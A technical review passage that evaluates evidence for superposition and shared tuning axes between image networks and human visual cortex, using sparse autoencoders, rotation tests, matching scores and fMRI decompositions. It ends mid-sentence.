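An autoencoder could raise an alignment score without recovering any features. Because it has more latent variables than there are units, matching may produce better pairs by chance, and regression has more variables to predict from.

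Longon and colleagues therefore added a control that replaced one trained autoencoder with one that had the same architecture but random weights. For soft matching, they compared the random autoencoder's latent variables with the trained latent variables of the other network. For regression, they used the random autoencoder's latent variables to predict the other network's units. If larger, sparser codes were enough to raise the score, this control should score about as high as a trained autoencoder.

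The control is more useful for regression than for matching. In the matching test, it compares random variables with learned ones, which would probably match poorly even if both autoencoders had only learned regularities in the images. A stricter control would train autoencoders on two untrained networks, or on two independent random mixtures of simple image properties. If matching rose just as much there, the gain would be weak evidence of how training had arranged the features.

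### Tests in trained image networks

Longon and colleagues next trained pairs of ResNet50 networks and pairs of ViT-B/16 vision transformers on ImageNet, again from different starting points. Soft-matching scores generally rose when they compared latent variables instead of units, but fell at the intermediate layer of ResNet50.

They suggest that intermediate layers represent simpler features that are already fairly well separated, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh the benefit of separating them further. This fits Colin and colleagues' finding that people understood learned directions better in deeper layers. But the explanation came after the result, and the intermediate layer's autoencoder may simply have been worse. One could check by comparing layers whose autoencoders reconstruct the activity equally well.

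Regression gave less consistent results. In theory, only the first system's features need to be recovered, because the regression weights can then mix them as the second system does. When Longon and colleagues predicted the other network's original units, latent variables generally scored higher than units did. They also report a gain in predicting human brain responses, for which the data are too limited to train a reliable autoencoder.

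When Longon and colleagues used latent variables on both sides, however, regression scores were lower than for the original units, except in the toy network with 32 units. They think the errors of two imperfect autoencoders add up, and that the autoencoders may also introduce spurious variables.

This result fits the theory poorly. If both autoencoders had recovered the same features, each latent variable would have a near-perfect counterpart, and regression should find it easily. The low scores suggest that the autoencoders recovered the features only in part, or that the two networks don't represent quite the same ones. Matching scores could still rise in either case because those for the original units left more room for improvement.

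The regressions may also have succeeded for reasons other than superposition. Each latent variable is a non-linear function of the units, so using latent variables can improve the regression whenever the relation between two networks is non-linear. Superposition predicts this improvement, because a linear readout cannot recover more features than there are units, but other explanations do too. The random autoencoder is a partial control, since its latent variables are also non-linear. A trained network with the same number of latent variables but no pressure towards sparsity would be a better one.

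Liu and colleagues tested two vision transformers: DINO, trained on unlabelled images, and CLIP, trained on images with captions. They used 40,000 ImageNet images for training and 10,000 for testing, and looked at each layer's response at a single position that summarises the whole image. The autoencoders had twice as many latent variables as units, with 64 latent variables active at once.

For most of the 630 pairs of layers, one layer's latent variables predicted the other layer's activity better than the first layer's raw units did. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activity, which are in superposition by construction, and found the same pattern. They take this as a sign that superposition describes the real activity well.

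This test is weaker than it looks because Liu and colleagues trained the two autoencoders together. Each layer's latent variables learned to reconstruct the activity of both layers, so they were trained for what the test measures, while the raw units had only a linear regression. The test images were new, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the latent variables' advantage, but the advantage may show only that a trained non-linear prediction beats a linear one. Liu and colleagues describe no control with random autoencoders. Longon and colleagues trained their autoencoders separately, which makes their comparison more informative.

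Many of the 630 pairs may also be of layers from the same network. The study used two sets of layers from CLIP and one from DINO. If each network has the usual twelve blocks, there are 36 layers in total, which form exactly 630 pairs. More than half of those pairs would be within the same network. Layers in the same network share a residual stream, so there is less reason to expect them to mix features independently.

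### How much depends on the assumptions

The formulas for RSA, CKA and regression assume white features, meaning features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Real features tend to occur together, as wheels and roads do, and some affect the activity much more than others. Liu and colleagues expect their qualitative conclusions to hold for real features too, but have not worked out the size of the effect.

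Differences in variance between features could have a large effect on the score. If ten of the features in the earlier example with 1,000 features and 100 units had 100 times the variance of each of the others, the expected RSA or CKA score would be about 0.7 instead of 0.09. The mixing is still random, but the ten strong features now dominate the similarities between images, and 100 units can represent ten features with little overlap. The score also hardly reflects the other 990 features, so it would stay high even if the systems shared none of them. Unequal features can therefore make two systems look more alike than they are, which is the opposite of the error that Liu and colleagues emphasise.

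The low scores also depend on the two systems mixing features in unrelated ways. RSA and CKA scores stay high if the same pairs of features overlap in both systems, even when individual units have different tuning. The same pairs could overlap if training tends to produce certain arrangements, for example by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together. Two networks that learn from similar images would then tend to develop similar overlaps.

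Matching also requires individual units to have similar tuning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some tuning is strikingly consistent across individuals and species, from cells in the primary visual cortex to face-selective cells. If brains and networks also mix their less prominent features in similar ways, the formulas for random mixing will overestimate how much superposition lowers their alignment scores.

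## Do brains and networks share the same individual tuning axes?

If every brain mixed its features in its own random way, a cell in one brain would rarely have a close counterpart in another, even if both brains represented the same features. Researchers can test for this by randomly mixing the responses of one system's units and checking whether the mixtures match another system's units as well as the original units do. If the original units match better, researchers call their axes *privileged*.

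### The rotation test

The scrambling is a random rotation of the activation space, which replaces each unit with a weighted combination of all the units. Rotation can lower a soft-matching score but leaves RSA and CKA scores unchanged.

Khosla and Williams used this difference to compare two hypotheses. Under the "arbitrary basis" hypothesis, networks learn similar population geometry, but which directions line up with individual units is accidental, so a rotated network should match another network as well as the original did. Under the "convergent basis" hypothesis, training leads different networks to similar units, so rotation should make the match worse.

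They recorded two networks' responses to the same images in tables *X* and *Y*, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. They then drew a random rotation *Q* and applied it to *X* gradually, as *Q*^α, increasing α from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). For example, applying the α = 0.5 rotation twice produces *Q*. At each step they calculated the soft-matching score between *XQ*^α and *Y*.

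The score fell steadily with rotation for two ResNet20 networks trained from different starting points. It also fell between ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The score fell in both early and late layers. Units in separately trained networks are therefore more alike than the arbitrary basis hypothesis predicts, although they are not identical.

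The score can fall under rotation without individual units having matching preferences. Suppose every unit in both networks responds more to high-contrast images, contrast accounts for half of each unit's variation, and the units have nothing else in common. Any unit in one network then correlates at 0.5 with any unit in the other, so the score is 0.5. A random rotation gives some of the new units a positive response to contrast and others a negative one, and the score falls to about zero. One could rule out this explanation by using only rotations that leave the average over all units unchanged.

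### Shared axes in brain recordings

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for privileged axes in several types of neural data from different brain systems. They found consistent axes across individuals, and across artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives. Brain systems also shared axes with networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images. Their conference abstract reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is better evidence that shared axes exist than of how closely they match.

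*Contravariance Theory* reports evidence from voxels as well as single units. Voxels can only have privileged axes if cells with similar tuning lie close together, as they do in the face patches. If each voxel pooled a random sample of cells, its tuning would be an arbitrary mixture, and rotating the axes would make little difference. Consistent voxel axes therefore suggest that different people's brains group cells with similar tuning together, but the individual cells in a group could still respond to several unrelated features.

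Khosla and Williams compared two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a hybrid of the two designs with fMRI data from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, who had each seen the same 1,000 images three times. Linear regression scores barely differed between the networks, or between the three visual pathways they examined. With soft matching, the convolutional networks scored higher than the transformers in the ventral stream, the pathway for object recognition. All the networks also scored higher there than in the other two pathways, as expected of networks trained to recognise objects. But this comparison involved no rotation, so higher scores could come from more similar features instead of better-matched axes.

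Regression can hide differences between axes because its weights can remix the network's units to suit each voxel. In a case study of responses to faces and scenes, *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems* (Prince et al., 2024) found that standard regression scores did not distinguish aligned from misaligned tuning. It recommends regressions with few weights, all positive, to limit the remixing. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes another compromise, a mapping stricter than ordinary regression but more flexible than soft matching. Nobody has yet estimated such a mapping, and how best to do so is unclear.

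### Why some axes might be special

The usual explanation for preferred axes is the ReLU, because the next layer's weights cannot undo a rotation applied before the ReLU. For example, if two units receive inputs of (1, −1), the ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Khosla and Williams suggest that such non-linearities favour some axes over others. Nerve cells have a similar non-linearity because they cannot fire at a negative rate.

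*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the favoured axes help a network do its task. The researchers trained 180 convolutional networks of two designs on CIFAR-10, with a second objective that either raised or lowered the soft-matching score between one layer of each network and the same layer of a reference network. For every layer tested, the networks with raised scores classified images more accurately than those with lowered scores, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

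They take this as support for the idea that privileged axes improve performance in networks with non-linear units. However, a network that copies the units of a good reference also copies its features, which could raise accuracy whatever the axes. Similarly, a network trained to avoid resembling the reference may lose useful features. A better test would compare networks trained to match the reference with networks trained to match a randomly rotated copy of it. The rotated copy contains the same information, so any difference in accuracy would come from the axes.

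A non-linearity may not be necessary, though. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, examined how a network's ability to predict brain responses is distributed over its units. They predicted one person's fMRI responses from all the units in a layer, then kept only the units with the largest weights and refitted the prediction. If a few units account for most of the predictive accuracy, removing the rest should reduce accuracy less with the original units than with rotated ones.

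It did so for some networks, including vision transformers whose layer outputs do not pass through a non-linearity. In some of these, the original units did as well as the layer's principal components. Among transformers with the same architecture, those trained on images with captions or on unlabelled images had more specialised units than those trained to classify labelled images.

Robinson and Bonner suggest the optimizer, the rule that updates a network's weights during training, as a possible cause. Common optimizers keep a separate running record for each weight, so they treat the unit axes differently from other directions even where the architecture doesn't. This could also explain why the effect depends on training. But Robinson and Bonner's test provides little evidence about whether the brain itself has special axes, because rotating the voxels would leave each unit's total weight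 over all voxels the same, and the test would still pick the same units.

### When similar populations must have similar units

A non-linearity can make the axes matter within each network, but the axes may still differ between networks. In *Contravariance Theory*, Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi prove that the axes must be the same under certain conditions.

The paper compares the inputs to the ReLUs in two networks. A layer is *weakly aligned* if an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant) turns one network's inputs into the other's for every image. It is *strongly aligned* if each unit has its own partner in the other network, with the same input apart from scale. The first theorem states that if two successive layers are weakly aligned, every unit that the task uses in the earlier layer has such a partner. A unit counts as used if its input crosses zero over the range of images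 and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight.

The proof depends on the bend in the ReLU:

1. As a unit's input crosses zero, its output changes from flat to rising, which produces a bend in the activity of the next layer.
2. An affine map can stretch or rotate activity, but it cannot remove a bend or add a new one.
3. If the next layers of the two networks are weakly aligned, their bends must therefore occur in the same places.
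4. Each used unit then needs a partner whose input crosses zero in exactly the same places. Given sufficiently varied images, the two inputs must be proportional.

How many units match depends on how hard the task is. If a layer has *d* units and must use at least *m* of them to reach a given level of performance, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of its units must match. For example, if a task requires 200 of a layer's 256 units, at least 78% must match. Yamins and Nayebi expect this fraction to be moderate or high in real networks but have not measured it.

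Their second theorem requires weak alignment only at the end of the two networks. If both networks are also *minimal*, which roughly means that no layer has redundant units, strong alignment extends back through the earlier layers. There are exceptions, but they would have zero probability if a network's weights were random. Trained weights are not random, and nobody knows whether training tends to produce the exceptions. Nobody knows whether brains are minimal either, though Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution would favour minimal brains because they save energy.

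Real networks never agree exactly, so they also prove approximate versions of both theorems. In the approximate version of the second theorem, the possible mismatch is multiplied by a constant at each earlier layer. They have not calculated these constants for real networks, so it is unclear whether the guarantee is still useful after several layers.

In transformers, the theory predicts matching units in the MLPs and matching components in the attention mechanism, but not in the residual stream, the per-patch lists that pass from layer to layer. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues, who looked in the residual stream, did not find privileged axes in vision transformers. This exception might also help explain why transformers had lower soft-matching scores with the brain. The specialised units that Robinson and Bonner found in transformer outputs are consistent with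 the theory, because an optimizer could concentrate activity on a few units without giving those units the same tuning in every network.

### Shared dimensions that need not be units

Systems can also share directions that do not line up with individual units. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for such directions among more than 200,000 principal components from image networks. Three sets contained trained networks that differed in random starting point, architecture or training task, and a fourth contained untrained networks.

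They showed the networks 872 images that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen. For each principal component of a layer, they calculated two scores:

- *Universality* is the median accuracy with which the other networks in the set predict the component. Each prediction is a linear regression from all the sampled layers of one other network.
- *Brain similarity* is the mean accuracy with which the eight people's fMRI responses predict it, also by linear regression.

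Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual responses on images not used to fit the regression. Most components scored near zero on both universality and similarity to the brain, but a small group scored high on both. The two scores correlated at between 0.61 and 0.68 in the trained sets, partly because components that account for more of the activity tend to be both more universal and more similar to the brain. After Chen and Bonner controlled for this, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

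In a late layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal components went beyond simple image properties and grouped images into kinds such as people, animals and food. Image similarities measured with these components correlated at 0.37 with similarities between the images' captions, compared with zero for the 100 least universal components. Untrained networks also had universal components, but these mainly reflected coarse patterns of light and dark and were much less similar to the brain.

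Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its ten or five most universal components and compared it with the brain using RSA. The trained networks' scores rose slightly, so a network can lose nearly all its dimensions and keep its measured similarity to visual cortex.

RSA depends mostly on the directions that vary most, and universal components tend to be among them, so this result does not mean that networks and brains have only ten features in common. Comparing it with the result from keeping the ten components that vary most would show how much universality itself contributes.

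The main analysis also cannot show whether the shared dimensions coincide with units. Rotating the units of every network and the voxels of every brain would change neither the responses along the principal components nor the regression predictions. Chen and Bonner repeated the analysis with single units or voxels as predictors and found a similar pattern across components. Repeating this check with rotated units would show whether any universal components line up with single units more closely than chance.

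The components that other networks could not predict may still contain shared features. Chen and Bonner suggest that these components are left over from random initialization or represent something that only one network has learned. Superposition is another possibility. If networks mix the same features at random into far fewer units, linear regression predicts poorly between them, so the components would look specific to each network even though every feature is shared. A simpler explanation is that regressions with thousands of predictors, fitted to only about 700 images, miss many weak components. Principal components cannot distinguish between these explanations, but Chen and Bonner note that sparse or non-perpendicular directions might be more universal.

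### What shared axes imply for superposition

Privileged axes are evidence against the idea that each brain or network mixes its features in its own arbitrary way, but they do not show that each unit represents one feature, because two systems could share the same mixture.

Suppose two brains have two units each. The units could represent two features separately, carry the sum and the difference of two features, or represent three features in superposition, using the triangle arrangement. In each case, if both brains use the same code, their matching score is 1, and rotating one of them by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.71 (assuming that the features are uncorrelated and vary equally). The rotation test therefore gives the same result for one feature per unit, for mixing without superposition and for superposition. In the second case, the rotation even recovers the two original features, one per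 unit.

The practical advantages of privileged axes would not require pure units either. Khosla and colleagues report that the axes in brains and networks need fewer active neurons and less wiring than alternatives, and that they help a system generalise. This fits Barlow's idea of a code with few active cells. But a unit that mixes two or three rare features could also be active much less often than a random combination of all the units.

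The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi also apply regardless of what a unit represents. If their conditions hold and a unit in one network responds to both cats and cars, the matching unit in the other network must respond to both in the same way. Superposition and shared axes could even have a common cause. The theorems guarantee the most matching when a task needs nearly all of a layer's units, and superposition is most useful when units are scarce.

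Independent superposition is harder to reconcile with the theory. If two networks each represent many more features than they have units, and mix those features in unrelated ways, they are not weakly aligned, so the first theorem does not apply. The second theorem would rule out such a pair if both networks were minimal and their final layers agreed exactly. But the networks' interference would differ, so their final layers would probably agree only approximately, which weakens the guarantee.

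The small networks of Longon and colleagues seem to be an example of independent mixing. Like those of Elhage and colleagues, they have a ReLU at the output but not on the units that store the features, so there is little reason to expect the networks to share axes. Repeating the experiment with a ReLU on the storage units would show whether features in superposition then form the same mixtures in different networks.

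Units in brains and trained image networks match better than chance, but incompletely. This could be because important features such as faces have their own units in every brain, while rarer features are mixed differently in each. Alternatively, each unit's mixture could vary slightly from brain to brain. Both cases could produce the same average matching score, but in the first, some units would have near-perfect partners and others would have none, while in the second, most units would match moderately well. Noisy recordings could blur this difference, so one would first need to correct each unit's score for its reliability.

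## Sparse features as a link between network activity and brain responses

Matching and rotation tests compare the units of two systems. The latent variables of a sparse autoencoder may be closer to the features than those units are. Some researchers train an autoencoder on the activity of an image network and then relate its latent variables to brain responses. Others fit a sparse decomposition directly to the brain responses.

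### Predicting voxels from latent variables

If separating a network's features helps to predict other networks, it might also help to predict the brain. Longon and colleagues tested this on four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pass the photographs through a pretrained ResNet50 or ViT-B/16 and record the activity of its penultimate layer. For ResNet50 they used only the centre of the image grid, and for the transformer the single position that summarises the image.
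2. Convert this activity into latent variables with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder learned from the network's responses to ImageNet and never saw brain data.
3. Predict each voxel's response with ridge regression, once from the units and once from the latent variables.
4. Correlate the predictions with the measured responses to photographs that the regression was not fitted to.

The voxels came from the high-level part of the ventral stream, which contains 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person.

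*Ridge regression* is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It chooses the weights *w* that minimise

Σ (measured − predicted)² + λ Σ *w*².

Without the penalty, a regression with many predictors and noisy data fits much of the noise. The experimenter tries several values of λ and keeps the one that works best.

Even a perfect model cannot predict the noise in a voxel's responses. The *noise ceiling* is the highest score that such a model could be expected to reach. Suppose the image-dependent part of a voxel's response has a variance of 1, and the noise in one presentation has a variance of 3. Averaging three presentations reduces the noise variance to 1, so the image accounts for half of the variance of the average. The ceiling is then a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, and a model with a raw correlation of 0.35 has reached about half of it. Longon and colleagues divided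 their scores by the average ceiling across each person's voxels.

For the first participant, replacing units with latent variables raised the score by 13.9% for ResNet50 and by 3.5% for the transformer. A score of 0.50 would rise to about 0.57 for ResNet50 and 0.52 for the transformer. The noise ceiling does not affect these percentages because both scores are divided by it. Longon and colleagues report very similar patterns in the other three participants.

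They suggest that the recovered features are "more neurally plausible" than the original units, but acknowledge that the autoencoder may have constructed new representations instead of separating features that the network had mixed.

### Other explanations for the gain

The comparison held the network, the layer, the photographs, the voxels and the type of regression constant. But the latent variables outnumber the units, depend on them non-linearly, and are mostly zero for any one image.

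Extra predictors don't guarantee a better score on new photographs, since they may only add noise. Non-linearity is a more serious problem, as it was in the comparisons between networks. Suppose a voxel responds only when an image property passes a threshold, and one of the network's units measures that property on a continuous scale. No weighted sum of the units reproduces the threshold exactly, but a latent variable with a similar threshold could, whether or not the network uses superposition.

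Ridge regression can also predict better from one set of predictors than from another that contains the same information, because it shrinks the effect of weakly varying predictors the most. If a predictor is uncorrelated with the rest and its squared values add up to *s*, the penalty λ reduces its weight to *s*/(*s* + λ) of what it would otherwise be. When *s* and λ are both 100, the predictor keeps half of its effect. If the autoencoder triples the predictor's values, *s* rises to 900 and the predictor keeps 90% of its effect. An autoencoder that amplifies the properties that brain responses depend on would therefore improve the prediction without giving the regression any new information.

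The autoencoder was also trained on over a million ImageNet images, while each regression used at most 10,000 photographs. That much extra data might help even a decomposition unrelated to superposition.

The 13.9% and 3.5% gains are also relative to the original units, not to the random autoencoder used as a control in the comparisons between networks. In both cases, a trained autoencoder without sparsity would be a better baseline.

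### One latent variable for each voxel

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, matched each voxel with a single latent variable, whereas regression combines many latent variables to predict one voxel. They used a ResNet50 trained with CLIP's method and five vision transformers, each trained in a different way, including CLIP and DINOv2. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder with 16 times as many latent variables as the layer had units.

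The brain data came from all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and covered nine areas, from V1 to regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes, words or food. Mao and colleagues rescaled every voxel and latent variable to the same mean and spread, then matched each voxel to the latent variable with the highest cosine similarity to it across the photographs. After this rescaling, cosine similarity equals correlation.

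The highest similarity for any voxel was 0.76, but the average over voxels was 0.24, even when the best match could come from any layer of any network. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of a voxel's variation. Noise explains part of the shortfall, but even if the noise ceiling were as low as 0.5, a typical match would account for about a quarter of the variation a perfect model could explain.

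Chance would not produce these averages. A twelve-layer transformer of this size has about 147,000 latent variables, and if all of them were random noise, the best would correlate with a voxel at only about 0.05 over 9,000 photographs. In the last layer of the CLIP transformer, the latent variables that best matched the face, body, scene, word and food regions also responded most to images of the expected kind. Two of the other transformers lacked such counterparts for bodies, scenes and words in their last layer.

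But the matches provide little evidence about superposition, because Mao and colleagues used the latent variables before the ReLU. At that stage, each latent variable is a weighted sum of the units plus a constant, and it can be negative. It is a direction in activation space and not yet a sparse feature. The comparison leaves out the ReLU, which could separate more features than there are units.

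The matching rule also favours large sets, as semi-matching does, because it matches each voxel to the best feature in a set 16 times the size of the layer. Mao and colleagues describe no comparison with the best single unit or with an untrained autoencoder, so it's unclear whether training the autoencoder improved the matches.

Sparse autoencoders may not be the best way to link a network with the brain. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) compares one with a method that splits visual features into reusable parts called prototypes. Both methods started from the activity of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and the prototypes predicted fMRI responses better. The autoencoder's five most important features for the occipital face area, a region that responds to faces, were associated with both text and faces. *Prototypes of the Mind* treats this mix as a weakness of the autoencoder, but it could also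 accurately describe a region that contains some cells for text and others for faces.

### A food component in the brain's own responses

A decomposition fitted to the brain responses needs no image network. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, used Bayesian non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates the table *D* of responses, with one row per photograph and one column per voxel, as

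*D* ≈ *RW*.

*R* lists how strongly each component responds to each photograph, and *W* lists how much each component contributes to each voxel. The Bayesian version favours solutions with many values near zero. The algorithm uses no information about what the photographs show or where the voxels are.

Khosla and colleagues chose the number of components with a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra components. This gave about 20 components per person, for between 6,500 and 9,600 voxels. They then looked for components that responded to the same photographs in different people and found five. Four responded most strongly to scenes, faces, text and bodies respectively, which earlier research had linked to this part of the brain. The fifth responded most strongly to food.

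The researchers preregistered their analysis before repeating it on four more people, whose top five components closely matched the original five. The original components accounted for about half of the repeatable variation in the new participants' reliable voxels.

Several controls suggested that the fifth component was not just responding to warm colours or round shapes. After Khosla and colleagues accounted for measures of colour, curvature and texture, its response still correlated at 0.58 with how prominent food was in a photograph. It also responded more to photographs of food than to photographs of other objects that produced similar activity in a late layer of AlexNet. The researchers then built a network-based model that predicted the component's responses to new photographs with a correlation of 0.83. Of 1.2 million ImageNet images, the 1,000 with the highest predicted responses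 all contained food.

*Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separately identified two food-selective regions in the same eight people. The preference therefore doesn't depend on one decomposition method, but its interpretation is less certain. *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex* (Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher, 2024) tested the component in six new people. It again preferred food in natural photographs and, to a lesser extent, in pictures of tabletops and similar scenes. It showed no preference for food when the objects appeared alone on a white background.

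*Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* interprets the response to food differently, as part of a broader response to objects that people pick up and use. A component can therefore recur reliably from person to person even if its label is wrong or too narrow. The same may be true of features that researchers name by looking at the images that most activate an autoencoder's latent variables.

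### What the components are components of

Khosla and colleagues assume that each component corresponds to a distinct population of cells, so the decomposition would only separate populations that are pooled within voxels. Longon and colleagues cite the same study among "some indications" that the brain may use superposition, but stress that this is uncertain.

Finding about 20 components in thousands of voxels does not seem to be evidence of superposition. The method cannot rule out superposition either, because it was not designed to find more components than voxels.

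*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the best neural code depends on the number of neurons. If natural images contain few features at a time and neural activity cannot be negative, the best code gives each feature its own neuron when there are enough neurons. When there are too few, it spreads each feature over several neurons in a way that compressed sensing can undo. Telling these cases apart requires single-cell recordings, because a voxel would appear to respond to a mix of features in both.

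### Comparing components across visual pathways

*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) applied the same factorisation to three visual pathways and several image networks, with 20 components each. The ventral pathway again had components for scenes, faces, bodies, food and text. The lateral pathway, which processes motion and social information, had components for group interactions, implied motion and hand actions, among others.

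They then used the components to define a new alignment score. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how often the two shared the same strongest component over 50 runs of the factorisation. This gives one table per system, and the score is the correlation between two systems' tables.

With linear regression, a trained AlexNet scored 0.18 for both the ventral and lateral pathways and 0.23 for the dorsal pathway, which helps guide actions. With the new measure, it scored 0.19 for the ventral pathway but only about 0.05 for the other two. Marvi and colleagues conclude that image networks share their axes of tuning mainly with the ventral pathway, and that regression hides this difference between pathways.

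The new score keeps only the identity of the strongest component for each photograph, so it mainly measures whether two systems sort photographs into similar groups. Marvi and colleagues found modest similarity in all three pathways when they matched the components one to one. The result is better evidence for shared groups of photographs than for shared tuning. Their study compares similarity measures and doesn't test whether the components are easier to interpret than single voxels.

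### Sparse autoencoders fitted to voxels

*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. The study fitted PCA, NMF, ICA and sparse autoencoders to the responses of each visual region in the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, with single voxels as a baseline. It used language and vision models to list about 1,300 visual concepts, such as "open mouth", and to label which photographs contained each one.

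For each component or voxel, they took the 0.2% of photographs with the strongest responses and calculated the share that contained a given concept, then multiplied that share by up to two for rare concepts. A concept counted as found if at least one component or voxel scored above 0.5. They chose the best pairs on half of the data and scored them on the other half. The synergy analysis by Klindt and colleagues lacked this safeguard.

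| Method | Concepts found, measured responses only | Concepts found, with predicted responses added |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 104 | 219 |

Compared with single voxels, the autoencoders yielded about two and a half times as many concepts from measured responses alone, while the three older methods yielded fewer. Combining voxels therefore doesn't always make them easier to interpret.

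The autoencoders had more chances to match each concept, though, and one good match was enough. Even a single autoencoder of the largest size had four latent variables per voxel, while each voxel was counted only twice, once for its strongest responses and once for its weakest. Testing as many random combinations of voxels as there were latent variables would show how much this matters.

The second column of results is harder to interpret. Wasserman and colleagues added responses that a model had predicted from about 120,000 photographs no participant had seen in the scanner. These predictions contain no measurement noise, which may explain much of the increase from 11 to 207 concepts for ICA. They may also contain some of the model's own features, in which case a decomposition would partly describe the model instead of the brain.

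One analysis bears directly on superposition. Wasserman and colleagues varied both the number of latent variables and the strength of the sparsity penalty:

| Latent variables per voxel | Concepts found, no sparsity penalty | Concepts found, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 25.0% |

With the strongest penalty, an autoencoder with half as many latent variables as voxels did nearly as well as one with four times as many. Most of the benefit therefore came from sparsity and did not require more features than voxels. K-means in the image network likewise did not need more groups than units. (These percentages come from the half of the data used for choosing models, so they are probably somewhat too high.)

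The concepts also recurred across people. When two people were compared, the sets of concepts found in the same region overlapped by 67% to 84%, but only two of nine regions overlapped significantly more than mismatched regions did. Across all eight people, six did. Much of the agreement between two people therefore involves concepts that appear in many regions.

### Why good predictions do not reveal the brain's own mixing

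Suppose an autoencoder recovers a network's features *z* exactly, and the brain's responses are *y* = *Az*. The best regression weights are then *A*. The regression works equally well whether each brain unit represents one feature, the units mix features without superposition, or they represent more features than there are units.

In the earlier example with faces, wheels and lettering, suppose the network stores the three features in two units, using the triangle arrangement, and the features are uncorrelated and vary equally. The table gives the share of variation that a regression can explain in each of four possible brains.

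| How the brain represents the three features | Predicted from the network's two units | Predicted from the recovered features |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per feature | 0.67 | 1 |
| Three units: face plus wheel, face minus wheel, lettering | 0.67 | 1 |
| Two units, same triangle as the network | 1 | 1 |
| Two units, triangle with the wheel direction reversed | 0.56 | 1 |

Recovering the features improves the prediction for the first brain, which has no superposition, but makes no difference for the third, which has exactly the same superposition as the network. So even if the gain that Longon and colleagues found comes entirely from separating the network's features, it shows only that the network mixes features and that the brain arranges them differently, which would be true if each brain cell represented a single feature.

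Even if a network's activity predicts brain responses well, the brain may not represent the features the network learned. In Marvi and colleagues' experiments, an untrained AlexNet reached about half of the trained network's regression score in all three pathways. Many sets of image properties, including some that don't come from training, carry enough information to predict a voxel's response fairly well.

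The regression weights would equal *A* in the ideal case, but in practice ridge regression divides the weight among predictors that carry similar information. For example, two identical latent variables would receive equal weights. Autoencoders often split one broad feature into several narrow ones and learn partly different features each time they are trained. A cell that responds to all faces might then have weights on separate latent variables for children's faces, profiles and smiles, and would appear to have several preferences even though it has one.

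## What these comparisons can and cannot establish about superposition in the brain

Most of the evidence from cortex shows that some combination of units picks out a more coherent set of images than single units do, or matches another system better. Superposition would produce this result, but so would several other codes, including one that needs only two neurons.

### Clean directions in a code with room for every feature

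Suppose that feature *z*₁ is positive for a red patch and negative for a green one, and that *z*₂ is positive for vertical stripes and negative for horizontal ones. Two neurons respond to both features. Measured from their resting rates, their responses are

*y*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *y*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
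| Green patch | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Vertical stripes | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Horizontal stripes | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | −1.41 |

Neuron 1 responds most to red patches and vertical stripes, and neuron 2 responds most to red patches and horizontal stripes. Their sum responds most to red patches alone. If two images have a similarity of 1 when they show the same thing and 0 otherwise, and all four kinds of image are equally common, each neuron has an interpretability index of about 0.5. The sum has an index of 1, so the synergy is 0.5. Yet the two neurons represent only two features, in perpendicular directions, and the difference between the neurons recovers the stripe feature, *z*₂, without interference.

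The example depends on features that can push a neuron below its resting rate. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ could only be present or absent, neuron 2's top images would already be red patches, and adding neuron 1 would not help. With three neurons, however, combining responses can help even when features are only present or absent. The sum of the cats-and-cars unit and the cats-and-horses unit ranks cats highest, and subtracting a third unit that responds to cars and horses leaves a response to cats alone. The looser definition that Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues use would count this as superposition because the directions for cats and cars overlap, but the stricter one, *m* < *n*, would not, because there are three neurons for three features.

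One should therefore expect synergy whenever features don't line up with units, whether or not units are scarce. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives several reasons why a network might mix features it has room to keep apart. Training may stop at a solution that is good but not the best. This is more likely for sparse features, because mixing two of them does harm only in the rare images that contain both. Features that tend to occur together may also share a neuron.

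Sometimes the computation itself calls for mixing. A network can multiply two numbers by using

*xy* = [(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²]/4,

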